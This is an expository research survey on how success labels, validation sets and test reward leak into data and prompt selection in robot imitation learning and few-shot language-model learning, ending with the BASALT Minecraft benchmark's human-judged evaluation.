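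An experiment in *RACE* illustrates why the average action error is such a weak signal of success. It added noise to a simulated robot policy, either a little throughout the task or more while the robot was aligning a lid with a box. Each change altered the average error by about 2.5%, but the noise throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while the noise during alignment lowered it by 40. The *RACE* score fell by 1% in the first case and 53% in the second.

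This score has its own settings, such as the number of similar states to compare. Its average rank correlation with success was 0.80 when the settings were tuned for each task and 0.69 when all tasks shared the same settings. If measured success guided the tuning, a user who can't measure success should expect a correlation closer to 0.69. That is still higher than the next-best score in the comparison, which averaged about 0.48.

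## When is it legitimate to select demonstrations by measured success?

Someone who trains a physical robot often has a better selection signal than any of these proxies, because they can watch the robot and judge whether it succeeded. If the robot must tie a rope around a cleat, a person can see whether the knot is right without writing a reward function, since recognising a finished knot is much easier than defining one in code. Many users already make such judgements when they run a policy several times before trusting it.

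The best reply to the argument against selecting by test reward is that the argument assumes a user who has only the demonstrations. The owner of a robot arm can also collect success labels by watching the robot, and so could reproduce a score that depends on those labels.

The reply doesn't work for every task, since few people could tell by eye that one simulated walker earns a reward of 3,300 and another 3,000. It works best when the outcome is obvious, as when a knot has to be tied or a box has to end up under a shelf. Several recent methods choose demonstrations for tasks of this kind.

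### Estimating the effect of a removal without retraining

CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, estimates the same quantity as leave-one-out removal with far fewer trainings and rollouts. With 120 demonstrations and 25 rollouts per policy, a full leave-one-out search would take 120 trainings and 3,000 labelled rollouts. CUPID takes two trainings, 25 labelled rollouts, and a calculation that uses about as much computing as another training.

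1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and give each rollout τ a return R(τ) of 1 for a success or −1 for a failure.
3. For each demonstration, calculate how the expected return would change if that demonstration counted for slightly less in training.
4. Remove the k demonstrations whose removal should help most, and train a new policy on the rest.

Step 3 uses an influence function, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example had a different weight. Let L be the average loss over n demonstrations and ℓ(ξ) the loss on demonstration ξ. If ξ receives a small extra weight ε, training minimises L + εℓ(ξ). At the minimum, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ is zero:

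∇L + ε∇ℓ(ξ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the parameters move: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The chain rule then gives the effect on the expected return J:

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

Each demonstration already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing ξ amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Therefore

J(trained without ξ) − J(trained on all) ≈ −Ψ(ξ)/n

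The left side is the true effect of leave-one-out removal, which the researcher with the walker estimated by retraining.

The approximation can be close, as an example with a one-parameter policy shows. Suppose θ is a walking speed, the loss on a demonstration with speed x is ½(θ − x)², and the return drops by 300 for each additional metre per second because faster walkers fall more often. Of 30 demonstrations, 29 show a speed of 2 m/s and one shows 5 m/s, so the trained speed is the average, 2.1 m/s. Retraining without the fast demonstration lowers the speed to 2.0 m/s and raises the return by 30. In the formula, ∇J is −300, H is 1 and ∇ℓ is 2.1 − 5 = −2.9, so Ψ is −870 and the predicted gain is 870/30 = 29.

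For a real robot, J has no formula, because it depends on how objects move when the robot touches them. A standard identity from reinforcement learning replaces ∇J with an average over rollouts, which leads to

Ψ(ξ) = E[(R(τ)/T) Σ Σ I(s′, a′; s, a)]

The sums run over every state-action pair (s′, a′) in the rollout and every pair (s, a) in the demonstration, and T is the number of steps. The term I(s′, a′; s, a) = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a) measures how much the log-probability of the action the policy took would rise if the recorded action were given more weight. Only R(τ) has to come from a person, so on a physical robot the selection depends on 25 yes-or-no answers.

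For neural networks, the result is much rougher than in the walking example. Agia and colleagues approximate H and compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers. They also add up the estimated effects of single removals, which ignores interactions between demonstrations. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

### What 25 labels can reveal

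The clearest case for success labels is TuckBox, a task in which a robot has to move a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the expert slides the box, and in 40 the expert first picks it up and repositions it. Before testing, the experimenters redistributed the weight inside the box. This made sliding unreliable, and the camera could not show the change. A policy trained on the original mix always slid the box and failed every time. After CUPID changed the mix, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.

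Analyzing the recordings alone could not have revealed this problem, because every demonstration had succeeded and the box changed afterwards. DemInf, which scores demonstration quality without rollouts, rated the more varied pick-and-place recordings lower, and the resulting policy kept sliding.

The reason CUPID works here is not obvious. If a policy always fails, its expected return is −1, and slightly changing the weight of one demonstration leaves it at −1, so the exact Ψ should be zero for every demonstration. For this type of policy, however, Agia and colleagues replace the action probability with a substitute that is easier to compute. The scores may therefore mostly measure how closely each demonstration resembles the failed rollouts, which would be enough to pick out the sliding demonstrations.

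In a second task, Bookshelf, the robot has to pull out a book, sometimes with another book on top that falls if the robot pulls horizontally. In the demonstrations, all horizontal pulls had a white background and most vertical pulls had a dark one, so the policy tended to choose its motion by the background. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. Each figure comes from 25 rollouts, so the 40-point gap is about three standard errors. On the knot-tying task, the gain averaged 38%.

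Labels can't help much if none of the demonstrations is harmful. In simulation, with 100 labelled rollouts per task, CUPID clearly improved on the original policy in Transport, where two arms work together. In Lift, the policy trained on all the data already succeeded every time. In Square, removing almost any demonstration, even a clumsy one, made the policy worse.

Agia and colleagues also used the cleaned datasets to fine-tune π₀, a large pretrained robot model, on the knot and box tasks, and it did much better than with the original data. A user could therefore collect labels once with a small policy and reuse the cleaned data to train another policy, at least when the problem lies in the demonstrations.

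### Learning what failure looks like

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) use success labels more simply in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a small classifier on the policy's own rollouts to predict, from the robot's state at one step, whether the rollout will succeed. The classifier then assigns each state s in a demonstration a predicted probability of success, q(s), and the demonstration's score is the average of q(s) over its states. Demo-SCORE keeps the demonstrations that score above the classifier's average prediction on the rollouts.

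Suppose the policy usually drops a spoon when it grips the spoon by the edge of its bowl. The classifier will give low probabilities to the arm positions of that grip, so demonstrations that use it will get low scores. The people who recorded them may never have dropped the spoon, because they could manage a grip that the robot can't reliably copy.

A classifier can also learn accidental features of one set of rollouts. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues collect rollouts from several checkpoints, train a separate classifier on the rollouts from each checkpoint except the last, and keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes at the last checkpoint. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, average success was 94.4% with this check and 88.5% without it. A policy trained on all the demonstrations reached 79.9%.

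The simulated experiments used 400 labelled rollouts each. On physical robots, Chen and colleagues used 100 or 125, and the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks that involved picking up objects. The original policy never completed a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, so they labelled each rollout by the share of five subtasks it completed, which still requires only a person watching. The rate of full success on that task rose from 0% to 20%.

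Demo-SCORE did less well when Agia and colleagues tested their own version of it. They found it relatively ineffective on the simulated tasks with demonstrators of mixed skill, and suggest this is because successful and failed rollouts there pass through similar states. It could not run on TuckBox, because its classifier needs examples of both success and failure. On Bookshelf, it seemed to associate failure with the stacked book instead of the misleading background. Chen and colleagues had mostly used demonstrations with visibly different strategies, which are easier to tell apart by state.

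### Labelling demonstrations instead of rollouts

A user may prefer not to run a poor policy on an expensive robot. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, offer a method called QoQ that needs only a small validation set V of successful demonstrations. For each state-action pair in the training data, it computes

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a), over all pairs (s′, a′) in V

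Here g(s, a) is the gradient of log π(a|s), scaled to length 1. The product is 1 if training on either pair would push the policy's parameters in the same direction, and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. A demonstration's score is the average over its pairs, and the method keeps the demonstrations with the highest scores.

Taking the maximum matters because most validation pairs are irrelevant to any given training pair. Suppose a recorded grasp has a product of 0.9 with one of 100 validation pairs and 0 with the other 99. Its maximum is 0.9, but its average is 0.009, which noise could easily hide. Lee and colleagues note that when the labelled rollouts are all successes, CUPID's score adds up the influences instead. On a physical banana-grasping task, taking the maximum worked better than averaging.

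In that task, the training data contained 60 successful and 40 failed attempts, and the validation set contained ten successes. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded in 86.7% of rollouts, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative method, which selects training data that resembles the validation data. On a simulated task of moving a can, with 100 successes and 100 failures, the success rates were 99.2% and 76.0%.

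The tests of QoQ used some information that a user might not have. Lee and colleagues kept as many demonstrations as there were true successes where they knew that number, and otherwise kept half. Keeping half would have given the same 100 demonstrations for the can task, but 50 instead of 60 for the banana task. In the can task, they also cut the reaching phase from QoQ's validation demonstrations, because successes and failures share it. They left it in for the rival methods, which do poorly without it.

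The same method can use labelled rollouts. On a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the original policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each training demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. The policy trained on the selected data did better than the original.

### Can a score do without success labels?

Other methods judge demonstrations by the recordings alone. *SCIZOR* (2025) estimates how much progress each part of a recording makes towards finishing the task, and removes individual state-action pairs that contribute little or repeat others. It reports an average improvement of 15.4% across several large datasets. SynIL's synergy score also uses only the recordings, although its settings depended on the true reward.

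Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, score demonstrations by smoothness, since skilled people tend to move smoothly. Their first measure, spectral arc length (SAL), breaks the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

SAL = −Σ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²)

Here fₖ is a frequency and Lₖ is the logarithm of its strength. Jittery motion has a more jagged curve and a lower score. The second measure, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), splits the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a smooth curve to each part, and averages the distance between the motion and the fitted curve.

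The table gives success rates on simulated tasks, in per cent, after training on the smoothest demonstrations or on all of them.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | TED | SAL | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| Tool Hang, skilled operators | 100 of 200 | 58 | 71 | 63 |
| Transport, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 46 | 55 | 39 |
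| Transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 36 | 54 | 42 |

The abstract highlights SAL's 16-point gain on Transport, but a user has to choose between the two measures before seeing any success rates. Across these five comparisons, SAL averages 67%, TED 59% and the full data 60%, so a user who always chose TED would have gained nothing. Kulkarni and colleagues offer a rule for choosing without reward, which is to use SAL for tasks with a lot of free movement and TED for tasks with precise contact. The choice mattered less on their physical robot. When they kept 100 of 200 demonstrations of pushing a block, success was 88% with TED, 84% with SAL, 68% with all the data and 59% with random subsets of the same size.

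These scores rely on someone having already removed the failed demonstrations. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested them on 3,900 machine-generated attempts to move a can, of which 716 succeeded. A policy trained on a random half of the attempts succeeded 36% of the time. Training on the half with the best SAL scores gave 33%, which was not distinguishable from the random half's result, and training on the half with the best TED scores gave 24%. Training on only the 716 successes gave 89%.

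Selecting by TED favoured failed attempts. In these the gripper often hovered in place, which a smooth curve fits well, while successful attempts included large movements that the curve could not follow. Kulkarni and colleagues did not design TED for this, and Bassi had to rebuild it from its published description. With a diffusion policy, TED again had the lowest average, but the difference from random selection was no longer clear. Keeping the attempts with the least jerk, a cruder measure of smoothness, now did better than random selection, at 21% against 12%. These figures all use the best checkpoint, but Bassi found that averaging over checkpoints changed only one of the comparisons.

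Smoothness may also matter less than the gains suggest. Among successful human demonstrations of the can task, SAL ranked a better operator's recording above a worse operator's 95% of the time, but ranking by length alone did about as well. Bassi explains that a longer recording adds more terms to the sum in SAL. Among recordings of similar length, SAL's figure fell to 63%, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few recordings. Some of SAL's benefit may therefore come from dropping long demonstrations, which a user could do without SAL.

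### Conditions for a fair claim

A score selected using success labels can be unfair even when the labels can be collected. The table shows how the studies that used labels obtained their results. A "yes" in the last column means that the comparison included a policy trained directly on the labelled runs.

| Study | Labels used for selection | Final test | Policy trained on labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
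| Agia and colleagues, simulation | 100 rollouts | 500 new rollouts | No |
| Agia and colleagues, robot | 25 rollouts | 25 new rollouts | No |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 400 rollouts | 256 new rollouts | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, robot | 100 or 125 rollouts | 30 new rollouts | No |
| Lee and colleagues, can and banana | 10 successful demonstrations | New rollouts | No |
| Lee and colleagues, cabinet | 20 rollouts | New rollouts | No |

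**A paper has to name the labels as an input when it states its result.** A reader who learns only that imitation learning reached 84% on Bookshelf would expect to match that with recordings alone. All three studies describe their labels clearly, but CUPID says in its introduction that the method works "without requiring additional supervision", which is true only if someone was going to label the rollouts anyway.

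The reported budget has to include every success label used. CUPID and Demo-SCORE state a budget of rollouts, but choosing other settings can require more. For the simulated tasks in CUPID, Agia and colleagues picked the smallest network that performed about as well as the original, and stopped training when more training brought no improvement. Both choices required measuring success outside the budget of 100 rollouts. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all used the same network and training length, but a user with only 100 labeled rollouts could not have tuned these settings the same way.

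Choosing how many demonstrations to remove raises the same issue. CUPID lets the user choose this number, k, and reports simulated results for a range of values. Anyone who picks the value with the best result is again selecting by test success. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several dataset sizes to get the best performance, and each size needs a training run and its own labelled rollouts.

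**The final score has to come from fresh rollouts.** CUPID and Demo-SCORE meet this condition, unlike the search in the walker example. In both, the labelled rollouts come from the original policy, and the final score comes from new rollouts of a retrained one. A lucky success in the first set may lead to a poor choice of demonstrations, but it can't inflate the final score.

**The comparison has to include other uses of the same labels.** Agia and colleagues gave Demo-SCORE as many labelled rollouts as CUPID, while DemInf used none. That is a fair test of which filter is better, but a user with labels could instead add the successful rollouts to the training data. Chen and colleagues tested this in simulation with all 400 rollouts. On the square-nut task, it raised success from 79.9% to 88.2%, while Demo-SCORE reached 94.4%. Filtering therefore gained 14.5 percentage points over the original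 policy, but only 6.2 over adding the successful rollouts.

Filtering had a larger advantage when labels were scarce. With about 80 rollouts, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%, while adding successful rollouts to the dataset reached 81.6%. A few failed rollouts can be enough to identify a bad strategy, but adding a few successful ones hardly changes a dataset of several hundred demonstrations.

The simplest alternative to QoQ is to watch every recording and discard the failures. Bassi reports that recordings in the can dataset last 55 to 147 steps, or at most about seven seconds, so a person could watch all 200 in under half an hour. The case for QoQ is stronger when no demonstration fails. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used ten recordings with a banana to choose the most useful half of 80 recordings of a robot moving other objects. The resulting policy succeeded at moving the banana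 in 93.3% of rollouts. It would still help to know how well a policy does if it also trains on the ten banana recordings.

*Evolutionary Selective Imitation*, the 2020 method that builds its own training set by trial and error, meets most of these conditions. The paper discloses that the method uses the reward and reports that it took 40 million steps on a two-legged walking task. On a video game called Plunder, the method trained on 200 levels and scored an average of 12.8 on 1,000 new ones. PPO, which also uses the reward, had scored 5.07. The paper also reports that the method did less well on some other games. Its settings were also chosen to maximise reward, and the paper plots test scores for several of them, so the new levels may have influenced the choice.

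None of the robot experiments with CUPID, Demo-SCORE or QoQ includes a policy trained on its own successful rollouts, so it is unclear how much of their gains a user could get without filtering. TuckBox is an exception, because the original policy never succeeded and so there were no successful rollouts to add.

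## Has the same inflation been measured in few-shot learning with language models?

Researchers have measured a similar problem in few-shot learning, which Rohin Shah compared to imitation learning in his newsletter. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. In few-shot learning, it has to do a task after seeing only a handful of worked examples. For instance, a user who wants to sort film reviews writes a prompt containing an instruction and five reviews labelled positive or negative, adds a sixth review without a label, and lets the model continue the text. This leaves the model itself unchanged, but in another version the user trains it a little further on the examples.

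The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. If researchers try a dozen wordings on 1,000 labelled reviews and report the accuracy of the best one, they have used far more than five labelled examples to get that result.

### Tuned and true few-shot learning

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish three kinds of few-shot learning. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but researchers choose the prompt or other settings using a large labelled validation set. In true few-shot learning, researchers must use the same few examples both to teach the model and to choose the settings. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the settings come from other datasets, which resembles borrowing an imitation learner's settings from a task that has a reward.

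OpenAI reported that CLIP, its model for matching images to text, classified ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples of the task. But Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

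Anyone who has a large validation set could train on it, so Perez and colleagues argue that tuned methods should be compared with ordinary supervised learning that uses the same total number of labels. Hussenot and colleagues make the same argument about imitation learning, where anyone who has the reward could train on it.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of choosing a prompt without extra labels. Cross-validation gives the model four of the five examples, checks how much probability it assigns to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been the fifth. Minimum description length (MDL) goes through the examples in order and predicts each answer from the earlier ones only. For K examples with inputs xₖ and correct answers yₖ, the two scores are

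CV = (1/K) Σ −ln p(yₖ | xₖ, all the other examples)

MDL = (1/K) Σ −ln p(yₖ | xₖ, examples 1 to k − 1)

MDL selects the prompt with the lowest score. The name comes from data compression, where a model that assigns an answer probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. A prompt that lets the model encode the answers in fewer bits presumably gives it more information about the task.

Five examples may be too few for choosing a prompt by cross-validation, as a hypothetical case shows. With prompt A, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on four examples and 0.05 on the fifth, for a cross-validation loss (average negative log probability, where lower is better) of 0.68. With prompt B, the probability is 0.6 on every example and the loss is 0.51, so cross-validation picks B. That choice is sensible if one case in five is like the fifth example but a mistake if that example was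 a rare exception, and five examples are too few to tell.

The main experiment used LAMA, a benchmark of 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born. For each type, Perez and colleagues collected up to 16 prompts from earlier work, 12 on average, and tried them on nine language models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-3. They averaged the scores over all 120 orders of the five examples, because order also affects the answers.

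Prompts chosen by either method were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompt that did best on held-out examples. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, which implies that a randomly chosen prompt would be roughly 6 to 12 points less accurate than the best, on average. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

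Cross-validation was also an unreliable way to choose prompts. For most model sizes, the prompt it selected had only a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation brought consistent improvement. Smaller models with prompts chosen on held-out examples often beat larger models with prompts chosen using five examples, so which model looked better could depend on the selection method.

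### Choosing hyperparameters with 32 examples

ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks called SuperGLUE, trains a model further on 32 examples. Its developers had used validation examples to choose several settings. Perez and colleagues varied two of these settings, the stopping time and the share of words hidden during training, which gave 16 combinations. They chose among these using only the 32 examples, and repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32.

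The scores in the table are percentages. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. In RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Settings | BoolQ | RTE | WSC | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 16 | 75.0 | 63.2 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Average of 16 (random choice) | 79.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 | 73.9 |
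| Chosen by MDL | 76.5 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| Chosen by cross-validation | 78.9 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Best of 16 on validation examples | 80.9 | 76.7 | 86.6 | 77.2 |

Both methods did slightly worse on average than picking settings at random. Compared with the best settings, the loss was 2% to 10% across the eight tasks. That was enough to drop ADAPET below two older methods, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8). Perez and colleagues conclude that validation examples can create a false appearance of progress. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the older methods' scores came from earlier publications, and Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could have designed such elaborate methods without validation examples.

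Some of the gap between chosen and best settings is probably selection bias. If 16 independent training runs on a task differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still score about 3.5 points above the average. The observed difference is 3.3 points. Runs that share checkpoints are not independent, so chance would add somewhat less. The same caution applies to LAMA, where the estimate of each prompt's accuracy came from 120 test questions. Some of the LAMA differences seem real, since a prompt chosen by test accuracy for one model also tended to suit models of similar size. But the paper doesn't separate luck from real differences, so its gaps are best read as upper estimates of what a few-shot user loses.

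### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze (2021), who developed PET, replied within months in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, where they argue that nobody needs to find the best prompt. PET trains a separate model with each of several prompts, uses these models to label a pool of unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on those labels.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts" tests PET, a method that finetunes a language model with each of several prompts and combines the results into one classifier. The tests used 23 prompts for each of three text classification tasks, with 10 or 100 training examples. The combined classifier consistently beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts came close to the result with all 23, and performance hardly fell when more than half the prompts contained random words. On RAFT, a benchmark with 50 training examples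 per task and no public test labels, PET came close to non-expert humans on 7 of the 11 tasks.

This is good evidence that few-shot methods can work without a validation set, although PET needs unlabelled texts. Schick and Schütze also found good settings on the first three tasks before turning to RAFT, which is partly multi-distribution learning by the 2021 definitions.

### Are newer models less sensitive to the prompt?

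Recent models are generally less sensitive to prompt wording than GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions from an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Both models date from 2025, and their scores are so close to 100% that a better prompt could improve them only slightly.

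The study also includes a small test that gave misleading results. On a separate set of 77 questions, one small model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. Anyone choosing a prompt on that set would have reported a gain of 17 points over the bare question. On the 1,037 questions, the model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same prompts.

Part of the sensitivity to prompts in older results came from rigid scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts each. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts, when the score depended on the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model judged whether the written answer was correct. LAMA's scoring was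 also strict, counting only the single most likely word, so some of the gap measured in 2021 may have the same cause.

Worked examples have also become less useful to strong models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Mathstral, a 2024 mathematics model, solved 83.8% of school maths problems without examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that such examples now mainly show strong models which answer format to use.

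Choosing which examples go into a prompt is the closest counterpart to choosing which demonstrations to remove, and findings conflict on whether it helps. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that selection had no significant advantage over random choice on 18 datasets when the prompt had room for many examples. *Refract ICL* (2025) reports that careful selection still helps even with very long prompts. *Meta-Sel* (2026) compared 12 methods on five open models and found that selection helped the smaller models most and sometimes harmed the larger ones.

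Sensitivity to the prompt has not disappeared, however. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes it as well documented, although its most dramatic figure, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from the older Llama-2. Newer systems may instead react to the requested output format or available tools, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026). This matters for agents, whose instructions can be long.

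### What automatic prompt tuning gains on new questions

Researchers now often let one language model rewrite the prompt for another. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) used GPT-5 to revise prompts for two smaller models, with 40 to 90 labelled examples per task. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples not used in tuning. On one legal task, a model gained 12 points on the validation examples and lost 2 on the test examples.

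About a third of the measured gain therefore didn't carry over to new questions. The other 5.2 points did, but a user with only five labelled examples couldn't have run this search. In a separate run, tuning raised accuracy on 64 test questions from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 didn't see them, and to 95.3% when it did. The main test sets had only 30 to 66 questions, and each configuration used one seed.

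Other recent results vary with the amount of data used for selection. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8 points on 120 new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others, where the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than in validation, and the paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. By contrast, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found no noticeable drop on 150 new ones, though it measured agreement between prompts, not accuracy.

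None of these studies repeats the 2021 comparison between choosing from a few examples and choosing from many, so they don't show how large that gap is today.

### Where the parallel breaks down

In both fields, researchers can choose examples and settings using more information than the paper claims, but the type of extra information differs. In few-shot learning, it is more labelled examples. Someone with five labelled reviews can usually label another hundred, and the claim becomes accurate once it says "105 examples". An imitation learning user who records another hundred demonstrations still has no reward function, so reporting a larger number of demonstrations would not correct a claim that relied on test reward.

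The substitutes also fail for different reasons. Cross-validation on five reviews is a noisy estimate of how well the model will do on other reviews, which is also what the final test measures. With enough labels it should rank prompts correctly, but on one of the SuperGLUE tasks, Perez and colleagues needed more than 2,000 examples before cross-validation chose better settings than chance. Action error on held-out demonstrations measures something other than the return, and adding demonstrations would not change that. Someone using imitation learning may therefore be worse off than the few-shot figures suggest, but we can't estimate how much worse from those figures.

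The parallel with imitation learning is much closer when a robot's owner can label its rollouts, because those labels can be counted like labelled reviews. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that testing language models with untuned prompts can also mislead, and it reports using up to 200 training and 300 validation examples in some of its prompt searches. For users who can collect that many labels, whether of reviews or of rollouts, a tuned score may well be more relevant than an untuned one.

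## How can benchmarks and papers keep the test reward out of selection?

The surest way to keep the test reward out of selection is to build a benchmark without one. Rohin Shah and his fellow organisers did this in 2021 with their Minecraft competition, BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks).

### Scoring agents without a reward function

Shah and colleagues described each of four tasks in a paragraph of English. The agent had to find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals next to a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Teams received recordings of people doing these tasks.

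The organisers ran the finished agents in Minecraft worlds that the teams had not seen. Each world had a new seed, the number that determines its terrain, so a team couldn't tune its agent to the position of one particular cave. Judges watched videos of two agents in the same world and decided which had done better.

A rating system called TrueSkill turned these verdicts into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. An agent's performance in a single match varies around its skill with standard deviation β. If we ignore draws, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

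P(A beats B) = Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c and c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

If A wins, its mean rises by (σ_A²/c) × φ(t)/Φ(t), and B's mean falls by the same expression with σ_B² in place of σ_A². A surprising win changes the scores more than an expected one. TrueSkill's usual starting values are μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. When one new agent beats another, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. The organisers chose each pair of agents to make the verdict as informative as possible.

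The organisers then put scores from the four tasks on a common scale by subtracting each task's average score and dividing by the standard deviation across agents. If all the agents perform about equally on a task, this standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it would turn trivial differences into large ones, so they never divided by less than 1. The final score was the average over the four tasks.

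### Why may developers watch their own agents?

A team could still train 20 waterfall agents, watch them all and keep the one that makes the prettiest waterfall. This selects agents by something very close to the final test, but BASALT allows it because anyone who wanted such an agent for real use could do the same. BASALT bans extracting data from the game's internals on the same principle.

Watching agents is also slow, which limits how much selection developers can do. A waterfall run can last five minutes, so watching one run from each of 500 checkpoints would take about 42 hours. A simulator with a reward function could score them all without anyone watching. Different people, using different worlds, judge the final agent, so a lucky run during development can't inflate its final score.

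### A constant reward on Hopper

Shah and colleagues had a second reason to distrust scores from video games and simulated walking tasks. An agent can do fairly well on some of them without learning anything from the demonstrations. Their main example is a Hopper agent from an experiment by Kostrikov and others, which reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, largely by staying upright. Kostrikov and others had fixed the discriminator of an adversarial imitation method at a constant value, so the agent received the same reward at every step, ln 2 or about 0.69, which contained no information about the expert.

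Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that any reward that is always positive acts as a bonus for survival, which makes it hard to credit a good score to what the agent learned from the expert. Such a reward can also teach the agent to depart from the expert's behavior. In their example, an expert moves from state A to state B and then to a goal, where the run ends. The agent could instead go from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. With the reward −ln(1 − D) and a discriminator trained to convergence on these two routes, the step from A to B earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10 and the step back earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total and the expert's route only 1.78, so the agent learns to take the detour.

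The alternative reward ln D is always negative, so it favours finishing quickly. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, it can give good results on tasks with a penalty for each step, even without expert demonstrations. They conclude that choosing between the two formulas requires some knowledge of the true reward, so the choice is another way for the test reward to influence the result. Their method also learns a reward for the state after a run ends, so that the same formula can work on both kinds of task.

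Some Atari games have a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues point out that agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well on them, because an agent that plays badly soon gets stuck or dies. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can stay alive without completing a task such as building a waterfall. A benchmark that keeps its reward could at least publish the score of an agent trained on a constant reward, so readers can see how much of each result comes from survival alone.

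*Can we hop in general?* (2024) distinguishes benchmarks, which should be relevant to some wider behaviour of interest, from test environments for a specific application, such as a simulator of the robot an engineer has to control. Hopper is a benchmark, so a high score on it matters only if it helps predict performance on other tasks.

### What two competitions showed

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, compare the first two competitions.

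| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Participants | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Judges | A small pool of contractors | 65 online workers |
| Verdicts that were draws | 80% | 28% to 44%, depending on the task |

Participation was modest in the first year. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and that about five teams used their own methods instead of adapting the organisers' behavioural cloning program. A sister competition, which had a reward function, attracted 1,190 submissions. The organisers suspect that the missing reward was one cause of the low participation, since participants found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent. In 2022, the organisers added an introductory task with a reward,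 which they believe helped increase submissions.

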